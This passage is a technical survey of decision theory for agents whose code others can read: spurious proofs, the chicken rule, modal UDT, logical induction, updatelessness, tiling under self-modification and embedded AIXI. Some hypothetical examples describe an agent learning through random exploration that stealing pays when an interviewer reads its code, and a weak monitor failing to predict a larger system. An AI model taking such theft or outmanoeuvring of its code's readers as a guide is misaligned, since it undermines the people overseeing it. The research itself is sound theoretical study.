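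An outsider can exploit the same loophole by choosing which valid proof an agent sees. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, considers an agent that accepts a proof from elsewhere, acts on it if it is valid and otherwise solves the problem itself. A malicious proof searcher can make this agent fail with a valid proof, so checking proofs does not protect it. In the case above, the searcher would look only for a proof that taking $5 gives $5 and taking $10 gives $0. If it found one, the agent would take the $5 and the statement would be true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

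### Playing chicken with the universe

The standard repair is a rule due to Vladimir Nesov, which Slepnev (2011) built into *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() != a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a u such that PA proves "A() == a implies U() == u"
    return the a with the highest u
```

The first loop, known as playing chicken with the universe, makes the agent do anything that PA proves it will not do. If PA proves only true statements, the loop never takes effect, but it still rules out spurious proofs. Suppose PA proved both that taking the $10 gives 0 and that it gives 10. PA would then prove that the agent does not take the $10. The first loop would make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. Each action therefore has at most one provable utility, and the order of the search no longer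 matters. If some action has no provable utility, the program gives up.

To run the first loop, the agent must be able to tell when no proof exists. Slepnev therefore gives it a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can have such an oracle, so the program defines the best choice but cannot be used to make it.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying for another reason, that the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule causes a further problem when others can read the agent's code. PA cannot prove which action the agent takes, because a proof that it takes one action is also a proof that it does not take the others. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA will therefore defect against the agent, even if the agent would have cooperated.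 A reader whose axioms are strong enough to prove that PA is sound may still be able to predict the agent.

Some form of the rule seems hard to avoid. Benson-Tilsen studies agents that ask the oracle about each action's possible utilities in a known order. He proves that such an agent is guaranteed to choose the best action, whatever the actions turn out to be worth, if and only if it asks about the highest possible utility first for every action. The agent above went wrong because it asked about $0 first.

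Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use this order and no separate chicken step. They also let the agent choose a policy instead of a single act, as UDT requires:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy p:
        if PA proves "A() == p implies E() == o": return p
return the first policy
```

E is the environment. If the agent returns a policy inside the loops, it actually gets the outcome o, because returning the policy makes the premise true. A spurious proof about some other policy can't make the agent do worse, since it has already looked for proofs of every better outcome and found none.

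Soares and Fallenstein apply the program to a case of blackmail. A researcher has copied a trading agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She releases it only if she can tell from the code that the agent will pay. PA proves that refusing implies a loss of zero, the best outcome on the list, so the agent refuses and she never releases the virus. A CDT agent would pay. It would not repair itself even if it could do so after she took the copy, because it regards the copied code's behavior as causally independent of its present choice.

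The proof search guards against spurious proofs only when an agent reasons about its own output. Suppose an agent instead uses the search on another program that always returns Low, in an environment where High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not return Medium. It therefore also proves that if the program returns Medium, the payoff is 3, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. The search may then name Medium as the best choice. Slepnev warned in 2010 that an agent reasoning about another agent this way would fail.

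### Modal UDT and fair problems

Logicians can work out what the oracle agent does without having an oracle. Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, explains how to turn both the agent and its world into formulas of the kind that describe FairBot. Take a world that pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so gives 10. Let a be "the agent takes action 1". Then:

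- a ↔ □(a → utility 10), from the agent's code.
- utility 10 ↔ a, from the world's code.

Substituting the second line into the first gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves that a implies a, so the agent takes action 1. In general, the agent's formula mentions the world only inside the box, because an agent can prove things about its world but cannot run it. A theorem of provability logic then guarantees that the formulas have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and an ordinary computer can find that solution. This version of the theory is called modal UDT.

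*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory on fair problems, provided that modal UDT's axioms are true and strong enough to prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. A problem is fair in this sense if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, and provability logic can prove this. On a fair problem, the axioms therefore also prove that modal UDT would get the rival's outcome by taking the rival's action. Modal UDT searches from the best outcome downwards, so it stops at the rival's outcome or a better one.

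The extra axioms need not be tailored to the problem, because adding a sufficiently strong consistency statement to PA is enough. These statements form a sequence of increasing strength, starting with the statement that PA is consistent, followed by the statement that PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

How strong the agent's axioms must be depends on the problem, and no single agent is best on every fair problem. Given any decision theory T, one can write a world that computes what T does in that same world, then gives the top prize to any agent that acts differently and a smaller prize to any agent that acts the same. T always gets the smaller prize. This world meets the formal condition for fairness because it pays every agent by its action alone, but it looks unfair and resembles the fine for acting like an FDT agent that Yudkowsky and Soares worried about. Modal UDT with stronger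 axioms can win the top prize where its weaker version does not, but there is then a different world in which the stronger version gets the smaller prize. The formal condition therefore does not capture everything people mean by a fair test.

The theorem also fails when the world responds to what is provable about the agent rather than to what it does. Suppose one reader pays the agent if PA proves that it takes action a, and another pays if PA proves that it does not. A program that always takes a gets paid by the first reader, and a program that never takes a gets paid by the second. But no modal agent can get paid by both, even though it knows which reader it faces. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so all of the agent's proof searches would succeed and it would act the same way in both cases. PA can prove this. For both readers to pay, PA would also have to prove that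 the agent acts differently in the two cases. It would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Games between different agents have the same difficulty. Participants in the discussion of Slepnev's 2011 model considered a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs trivial. They found different programs harder, and their solutions worked only by favouring one outcome in advance, as FairBot does. They had no approach for players with different payoffs.

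### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor usually has more computing power than the agent. Gary Drescher described a reversed case, Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has more and seems to do worse because of it. The predictor can only reason about the agent's code in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's whole program, so it finds out whether the opaque box is full before it chooses. Either way, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent too weak to run the predictor might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

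*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (LaVictoire, 2015) makes the case precise by giving the agent and the predictor different proof searches. One searches all proofs in PA, while the other searches only proofs up to length N, but in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove PA sound. The agent looks for the highest payoff first, and the predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box.

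| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent's choice | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | One box | $1,000,000 |

In the first row, the predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove how it ends by retracing its steps. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes gives $1,001,000. That is the first payoff the agent checks, so it takes both. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both gives $1,000 and doesn't prove a higher payoff for either action, so the agent again takes both. The predictor finds a short ZFC proof of all this.

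In the second row, the agent's search is the finite one, so PA can prove whatever the agent does. ZFC can prove that PA proves nothing false. The agent therefore has a short proof that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes one box. It has no proof that any choice gives $1,001,000, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

The agent in the first row loses partly because PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no reason to trust the predictor's proofs. A commenter on LaVictoire's post suggested that two-boxing may then be right. That is reasonable given what the agent can prove, but two-boxing leaves a powerful agent $999,000 poorer than a weaker one with better axioms. The first row is also the more likely arrangement when a person or a small monitoring program reads the code of a much larger system.

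A player can even benefit from being the weaker predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, also from Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human is too weak to predict the agent and knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor. This in effect lets the human move first, by writing 9. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing.

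UDT was supposed to prevent this sort of loss by choosing a policy before taking observations into account. But a program that searches every PA proof has already taken into account everything PA can prove, including what the predictor did. To take one box, it would have to choose before using some of those theorems, and the proof-based theory doesn't specify which ones.

### Measuring counterfactuals by the length of proofs

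The chicken rule blocks an agent's spurious proofs about itself but doesn't explain what makes them spurious. One natural idea is that they are indirect. The proof that taking the $10 gives $10 uses a line of the world's code, whereas the proof that it gives $0 depends on a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant developed this idea into the conjecture that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ really is what would follow if φ were true. The conjecture left "much shorter" and "really" undefined, and participants who doubted it but could not refute it nicknamed it the trolljecture.

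Sam Eisenstat refuted it. The program in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* is small:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1: return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    else: return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() == 1 implies U() == 10": return 1
    else: return 2
```

PA proves that action 1 gives a utility of 0, even though PA is consistent and action 1 would intuitively give 10. To see why, suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then it gets 10, so PA is consistent. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves that action 1 implies a utility of 10. PA can also verify that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. But getting 10 requires PA to be consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. This contradicts the consistency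 of PA, so action 1 implies a utility of 0.

PA has no proof of the opposite claim, that action 1 implies a utility other than 0, so the wrong answer counts as correct under the conjecture. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Limiting proof length does not help. If the agent searches only proofs up to length n, the wrong claim has a proof whose length grows logarithmically with n, while every proof of the right claim is longer than n.

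Eisenstat attributes the error to reasoning backwards from the action to its cause. If we assume that the agent takes action 1, we can infer that the proof search must have succeeded and then draw conclusions from that success. This reasoning is logically valid, but a counterfactual should change an action and trace only its effects. Pearl's operator does this by cutting the arrows that lead into the action, but nobody had an equivalent operation for proofs.

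In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, LaVictoire tried a version that adds the facts one wants to hold fixed as premises. In Eisenstat's example, these are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. They contradict each other, so every statement can be proved from them, but some statements have shorter proofs than others. One can read off the code of U that action 1 yields 10, while the proof that it yields 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. LaVictoire scored each statement between 0 and 1, with a score near 1 if the statement has a short proof and its negation has only a much longer one. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version as well.

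LaVictoire noted another weakness of the scores. If the premises lead quickly to a contradiction, every statement and its negation have fairly short proofs, and no score comes close to 0 or 1. A mathematician might say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, because the proof that it is true is so long, but hardly anything about what would follow if 1 equalled 2. An agent that can quickly work out its own choice has the same problem with every option it rejects, because assuming that it takes that option quickly leads to a contradiction.

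A later proposal, *Counterfactual Induction*, does give definite answers about impossible worlds. It adapts logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, by replacing ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of valuation so that its answers depend on proof length. But a definite answer can still be intuitively wrong, as Eisenstat's example showed for the original conjecture.

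The problem persisted in 2026. It led to the DIMCID error that Duclaux and colleagues corrected that year, and to Filan's doubts about overwriting a simulated opponent's prediction. Computer-checked proofs can now establish exactly what such programs do, but they cannot supply the missing definition of what the programs would have achieved by acting differently.

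## Updateless choice with learned beliefs about mathematics

UDT requires an agent to choose a policy using its prior beliefs. This is straightforward when the agent is uncertain about coins or cards, but much harder when it is uncertain about mathematics, including what another program will output, as in Agent Simulates Predictor.

### Keeping a low card hidden

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses a card game to show why an agent might want to choose updatelessly if others can read its policy. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces p, his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own losses are set so that he does best by announcing what he really believes. He cannot see Alice's face, but he reasons well about how she plays, as he could if she were a program and he had her code.

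Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob knows that any card she hides is high.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show a card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If she shows low cards with probability r, Bob gives a hidden card a probability of 1/(2 − r) of being high, and her average loss is 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars. This loss rises with r, so she does best never to show a low card, even though showing one would save her money each time she draws it.

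Demski and Garrabrant say this game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads, and nothing otherwise. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. But a policy of paying earns $45 on average (½ × $100 − ½ × $10), while a policy of refusing earns nothing. Hiding a low card is like paying Omega because it costs Alice 25¢ when the card is low and saves her 75¢ when the card is high.

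Anyone who sides with MacAskill about Bomb will say that Alice should show the card once she has seen it. The card game makes that position harder to defend, because it only requires Bob to know how Alice plays, not a perfect predictor or a strange being with money to give away.

### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Wei Dai's first version of UDT, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. His second, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write them like this, in slightly simplified notation:

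UDT 1.0: π*(o) = the action a that maximises E[u | π*(o) = a]

UDT 1.1: π* = the policy π that maximises E[u | π* = π]

Here u is utility, o is an observation, and π* is the agent's name for its own policy, so π*(o) = a means "I do a when I see o". The expectation E uses the agent's prior. Neither formula conditions on o having happened, which makes both rules updateless. In counterfactual mugging, both rules assign an expected value of $45 to paying on heads and $0 to refusing, so an agent following either rule pays.

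UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 agents can choose differently when they have to coordinate with themselves. Suppose someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. She simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads has to estimate the probability q that it would take the $20 on tails. If it does not treat its choice on heads as evidence about this, taking the $20 is worth 20q and taking the $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so it takes the $10 whenever q is below one third. It reasons the same way on tails, so it takes the $10 on both sides and its low estimate is correct. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and chooses the best one, which is to take the $20 on both sides.

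UDT 1.1 needs a much larger search to achieve this. An agent with two actions and 20 possible observations has 2²⁰ policies, about a million, and each extra observation doubles the number. Demski and colleagues think it is infeasible to build powerful agents that choose all their responses in one calculation, so they prefer to work with UDT 1.0 despite its flaw.

UDT 1.1 is what MacDermott and colleagues call updateless EDT. It needs no arrows between programs, but it requires the agent to have sensible expectations about policies it will not follow. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knows its own code would face EDT's problem with acts of probability zero. A real program has not worked out everything that follows from its code, so it needs probabilities for mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

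### Prices for mathematical sentences

In 2016, Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed logical induction, a way to assign such probabilities that treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence, such as "this program returns 5 on input 12", has a price between $0 and $1 on each day, and a share in it pays $1 if the sentence is true. A price of $0.30 represents a belief of 30%. A separate process works through proofs and publishes more theorems each day.

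The traders are efficient programs, meaning their running time grows only polynomially with the number of days. They buy and sell at each day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed bound. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

Logical induction relaxes an older test of rational belief, under which an agent's beliefs are incoherent if a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose money on. Demski and colleagues explain that this test assumes the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. A bookmaker who knew every theorem could take money from anyone who did not, so logical induction requires only that beliefs be hard to exploit.

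Suppose a slow program answers "yes" on a tenth of its inputs, and no efficient program can find a pattern in which ones. If the market price of "yes" stayed at 50¢, a trader could sell one share for each input and pay out 10¢ on average, so its profit would grow without limit. The price must therefore move towards 10¢. An agent that uses these prices as probabilities has a reasonable opinion about what the program will answer long before anyone has run it, which proof search alone could not provide.

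The guarantee covers only the long run. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything.

### Actions the agent never takes

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two obstacles to building a decision theory on these prices. The first is a version of the five-and-ten problem. Each day an agent can take $5 or $10. It uses the market to find the expected payoff of each action, conditional on taking that action, and takes the one with the higher expected payoff.

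Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. Every day it correctly bets that taking the $5 will pay $5. It also bets heavily that if the agent takes the $10, the payoff will be worse than $5. This second bet lowers the expected payoff of the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The bet is then cancelled because its condition did not come true, and the trader loses nothing. It can do the same the next day, and no other trader has enough money to correct the price. The market meets the definition of a logical inductor, yet the agent takes the $5 forever.

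A reply to the post observed that the problem disappears if the logical inductor's market respects propositional logic and gives every proved sentence a price of 1, since it is easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10. But an agent needs learned prices mainly where it cannot find such a proof and has to generalise from experience, and it has no experience of actions it never takes. Another participant suggested giving money to traders who bet on every action. This would not bankrupt the bad trader, because its bets count only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

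The obvious remedy is exploration: the agent takes each action with a small probability ε, regardless of what the market predicts. It then takes the $10 often enough to learn what that action pays. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case with no bearing on its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent too sure which action it will take should take a different one, which resembles playing chicken with the universe.

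They also explain why ordinary doubt about one's hardware does not serve the same purpose. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning. If this is why it turns left, its reasoning is faulty, even though every conditional probability is well defined.

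Exploration is risky because some actions are disastrous even once. It can also mislead an agent whose code others can read, because an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a matter of policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a theft that happens only through random exploration, or may forgive it as a freak event, so the agent learns that stealing is beneficial. If the agent made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

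The same error destroys cooperation with an imitator. Suppose an agent starts out cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to predict its move and copy it. When the agent defects at random, the opponent cannot foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns to defect because its move never seems to affect the opponent's. The opponent learns to expect defection, and both end up with 0.

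Garrabrant reduces this to a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has exactly the agent's own beliefs. The agent gets the $5 or $10 it takes, plus a larger reward for being expected to take the $5. Suppose this reward is $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5, and the agent explores by departing from its usual choice 1% of the time. An agent that usually takes the $5 averages $104.05, while one that usually takes the $10 averages $10.95. But the prediction is the same whether or not the agent explores on a given day, so the agent always finds that taking the $10 earns it $5 more, and it settles on the $10.

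### Computations the agent has already done

Garrabrant's second obstacle is Alice's card game with a mathematical fact in place of the card. The agent has calculated a bit b. The reader is far more powerful than the agent and knows how the agent would act for either value of b. It has not yet learned b and considers both values equally likely. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If b is 1 and the reader predicts that the agent would have taken the $5 if b had been 0, the agent also receives a large reward, say $100.

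The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1, which yields $57.50 on average. An agent that learns from experience takes the $10 in both cases and gets $10. When b is 0, no reward is available, so taking the $10 is better. When b is 1, the agent's choice cannot change what it would have done if b were 0. Exploration cannot help, because this reader can also foresee the agent's random choices.

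Garrabrant argues that situations like this are common. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though refusing does her some social harm, so that others learn nothing from her silence when she does have one. Poker players often do the same. He is more concerned that the agent's decision rule is unstable. Before it has calculated b, the agent can foresee that it will take the $10 whatever b is, so it would like to bind itself to take the $5 if b is 0. An agent that can edit its own code would then want to replace its decision rule.

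With a real card, UDT solves the problem by using the prior to choose a policy. But a logical inductor has no prior in the required sense, because it does not update its prices by conditioning on each new theorem. The agent could choose its policy using the prices from an earlier day, but the theory has no rule for choosing the day. The first day's prices are close to arbitrary, and a later day's may already reflect the value of b.

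Sam Eisenstat has proposed a partial repair called Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues describe. It treats tomorrow's whole list of prices as tomorrow's observation. Today's price for each sentence must then equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by today's probability for each list. For example, if a sentence is priced at 0.60 today and the only possible lists price it at 0.90 and 0.30, each list must have probability one half. Under this condition, the change from one day's prices to the next counts as a Bayesian update, and a policy assigns an action to each possible list of prices.

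A sentence that describes the whole list is longer than any sentence on the list, so the original market has no price for it. Eisenstat has to add prices for these longer sentences, but his conditions do not determine the added prices well. For example, the conditions allow a market that is certain its prices will never change, and such a market learns nothing it could count as an observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would help, such as requiring an agent that believes a general law to believe each of its instances, even those too long for the market to have considered. They have not proved that these conditions are enough.

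### Living with a bad prior

An updateless agent keeps any mistakes in its prior, even if the prior is well defined. Suppose an agent begins with a probability of one half that there is a rich reader who pays $100 to any program that would burn $10 on learning that no such reader exists. Under that prior, the policy of burning the money has an expected value of $45, as in counterfactual mugging. The agent then finds conclusive evidence that the reader does not exist, and burns the $10. If the occasion recurs, it burns another $10, whatever further evidence it has found. Burning is worthwhile only if the probability that the reader exists is above one in eleven. A more sensible prior would have put it well below that, but a UDT agent never revises the prior it uses to choose.

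This doesn't mean that UDT agents ignore evidence. A policy can respond to observations, and Demski and colleagues show when it will do so in the usual way. For any policy φ, the agent's expected utility splits into branches:

E[u | φ] = Σ P(o | φ) × E[u | φ, o]

If the agent's response to one observation has almost no effect on the payoffs or probabilities of the other branches, the best response is the one an ordinary updating agent would choose. UDT differs from ordinary updating only where, according to its prior, branches affect one another. Someone who reads the agent's code and reacts to what it would have done in another branch creates such an effect.

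Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely beforehand, and Omega shows the agent several practice flips before the flip that counts. In one version, Omega asks only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice flips. The agent should estimate the chance of heads from the flips and pay if it is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice flips it might have seen. Here the agent should always pay, even after a long run of heads, because being willing to pay after one run raises its chance of a reward in worlds where the run was different. In each case, the agent should use the evidence if Omega does. Demski and colleagues would like agents to treat mathematical evidence the same way, which would limit the damage from terrible starting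 prices, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

Demski and Garrabrant raise a problem that even a good prior does not avoid. UDT follows the policy that the agent's earlier self would have wanted, which makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. A program smaller than its world will sometimes think of possibilities that its earlier self never considered and so had no opinion about.

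One could reply that updatelessness need not apply to everything, since an agent can decide in advance which information should influence which action. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* considers this version and argues that it still leaves the hard part unsolved, because the decision about what to ignore depends on the prior. In the game of Chicken, suppose that both players get 2 if both yield and 0 if both insist, and that if only one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. An agent that insists whatever it learns about its opponent does well against opponents who look first and then give way. It does better than they do only if fewer than half of the agents it meets are equally stubborn. Two agents with optimistic priors will both insist and get nothing, because they had decided to ignore any evidence that could have warned them. Similar reasoning can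 push agents to commit before they have thought very much.

Other proposals, known as *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, soften the rule by letting an agent change some of its prior probabilities without fully updating on what it sees. An agent that thinks of a new hypothesis could add it to its prior and then choose the policy that the enlarged prior favours. In counterfactual mugging, it would still pay after seeing heads, since seeing heads gives it no new hypothesis. Demski defended this approach in 2024. It needs a principled way to distinguish improving a prior from merely updating it, and a hostile reader of the agent's code would have an incentive to supply "new hypotheses" that shift the prior in the reader's favour.

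In 2025 Demski suggested drawing such a line with geometric UDT. The designer divides the possible worlds into groups, and the agent must choose a policy such that no alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. If all worlds belong to one group, this is ordinary UDT, and the agent pays Omega. If heads and tails are separate groups, paying costs the heads group $10 and gains the tails group $100. Neither policy is better for both groups, so the agent may refuse. Similarly, if worlds with and without the imaginary rich reader form separate groups, the agent need not burn its money to benefit the first group. How a designer should choose the groups is an open question, and the choice determines whether the agent behaves updatelessly.

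Dai has become less confident in UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he points out that UDT assumes an agent values all its possible selves impartially, whereas people seem to care specially about the self they turn out to be. He also recalls a puzzle in which most agents are UDT agents that cooperate with one another, a few are CDT agents that defect, and nobody can tell which are which. With the payoffs used so far, if a share f of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 3f − 1 and a defector averages 3f, so the CDT agents always average 1 more. If the agents could read each other's code, this advantage would disappear, because the UDT agents could identify the defectors and stop cooperating with them.

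### Whether the agent will keep its rule

A reader who relies on a program's code also needs to know that the program will not rewrite that code before acting. An agent that regrets its decision rule might do so, and CDT agents regret theirs in Newcomb's problem. Researchers say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it sees no reason to get rid of it.

Early work on tiling considered agents that act only on proofs. Löb's theorem blocked this approach because such an agent would have to prove that whatever its successor proves is true, which it cannot do in general if the successor uses the same axioms. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses programs that refer to their own descriptions and finds a related limit on checking proposed changes to a program. It concludes that only restricting the computation, such as by bounding evaluation or allowing only a finite set of proposals, can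 remove this limit.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not arise for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this to give what they believe are the first published tiling theorems for UDT. Their theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that a policy's payoff is determined by its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same payoff. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short because a UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy at once and never has to trust a later decision. Realistic agents cannot foresee exactly what their later selves will do, and Demski and colleagues want a theorem that allows for this.

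For UDT 1.0, they use five assumptions:

1. Rewriting one's code to force a later action is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it and then taking that action anyway.
2. Each self-modification changes the response to only one other observation, and does not force further modifications.
3. The agent expects "whichever later action belongs to the best pair of actions" to be worth at least as much as it now calculates the best pair to be worth.
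4. The later action that looks best on its own is the same as the one that belongs to the best pair.
5. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will produce.

The proof compares a self-modification with the best alternative that leaves the code alone. The first two assumptions imply that the modification is worth no more than some pair of actions, one now and one later, that the agent could take without modifying itself. The third lets the agent replace the specific later action with a description of it. The fourth turns that description into "whatever my later self judges best", and the fifth lets the agent drop the description as something it already knew. The modification is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the code alone.

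The third assumption is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The fourth excludes cases like the choice between $10 and $20, where UDT 1.0 would have good reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. The theorem concludes only that the agent has no strict preference for changing its code. The agent may still be indifferent, and someone reading its code would want a firmer assurance. But the theorem does show an agent trusting its later self because of the rule that later self follows, without predicting what it will do.

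*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* continues work on the third assumption. It allows the agent's estimate to be wrong by some amount ε and proves that the agent then gains at most ε from any self-modification. For a certain kind of learning agent, the average error shrinks to zero over time.

This requires a new assumption, that the agent's action after one observation carries no information about its action after another. In the paper's example of what goes wrong without it, action A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does after another observation, and action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if choosing A makes the agent expect the bad case and choosing B makes it expect the good one, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8 and chooses B. An agent reasons the same way when it cooperates with a copy that has seen something different,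 so the assumption excludes some of the cases that motivated UDT. The paper offers two ways to drop the assumption. The agent can give up the guarantee of finding the best policy overall, or it can explore, which brings back the problem with the security guard's interview.

Demski has also worked on a successor to *Understanding Trust*. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the idea came from Garrabrant, who suggested strengthening the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. An agent that could tell its other instances what it was going to do might avoid the coordination failures that the fourth assumption currently rules out. Demski discarded a first proof sketch, which was wrong, and then several drafts of a formal version.

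## Learning agents that include themselves in their world model

The theorems about UDT take the agent's beliefs as given, but an agent that meets unfamiliar programs has to learn what to believe about them. The standard ideal of a learner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and which no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, and gives each a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. It updates these weights on its observations and rewards, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

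*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating her. This causes trouble when the environment contains another AIXI. A Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the truth if the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses do not include a world with another AIXI.

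If an agent's list of hypotheses lacks another agent's policy, adding that policy does not solve the problem, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. When agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its list, agent 1's beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. Agent 2's list may then lack agent 1's new policy, and adding it can change agent 2's policy in turn. The lists therefore have to be rich enough from the start to contain the agents that reason with them.

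The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence generated by some program. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and prove that it can fail in a very simple world, where each percept repeats the action the agent has just taken. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule, although a person would find it easy. An agent that plays repeatedly against its own copy is in this kind of world, because the copy's move always matches its own.

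In the proof, an adversary chooses a sequence of actions that no program could compute. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They think it is unlikely to also learn environments that involve chance, but this is an open question.

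### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues develop the same idea into a general theory. Their agent's hypotheses are universes. A universe λ specifies the probability of each action the agent might take, as well as of each percept, given the history h so far. The agent's overall prediction ρ is the average of all its universes, weighted by their current probabilities w. It updates the weights twice in every step:

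After taking action a: w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

After seeing percept e: w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

AIXI updates its beliefs only on its observations. An agent that also updates on its own actions treats them as evidence about which universe it is in, and so about any other agents there.

To choose, the agent looks for an embedded best response. This is the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward when actions follow π and percepts follow ρ:

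π* = the policy π that maximises E[reward | actions from π(a | h), percepts from ρ(e | h, a)]

The term ρ(e | h, a) is an ordinary conditional probability. It reflects both the effects action a would have within each universe and the evidence a provides about which universe is real.

Such a term is undefined when the action has probability zero. EDT faces the same difficulty when a program can work out its own choice. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require ρ to give every action a positive probability after every history. It is enough for ρ to include one universe in which everything happens at random. The agent must then always have some doubt about what it will do, even if it has read its own source code.

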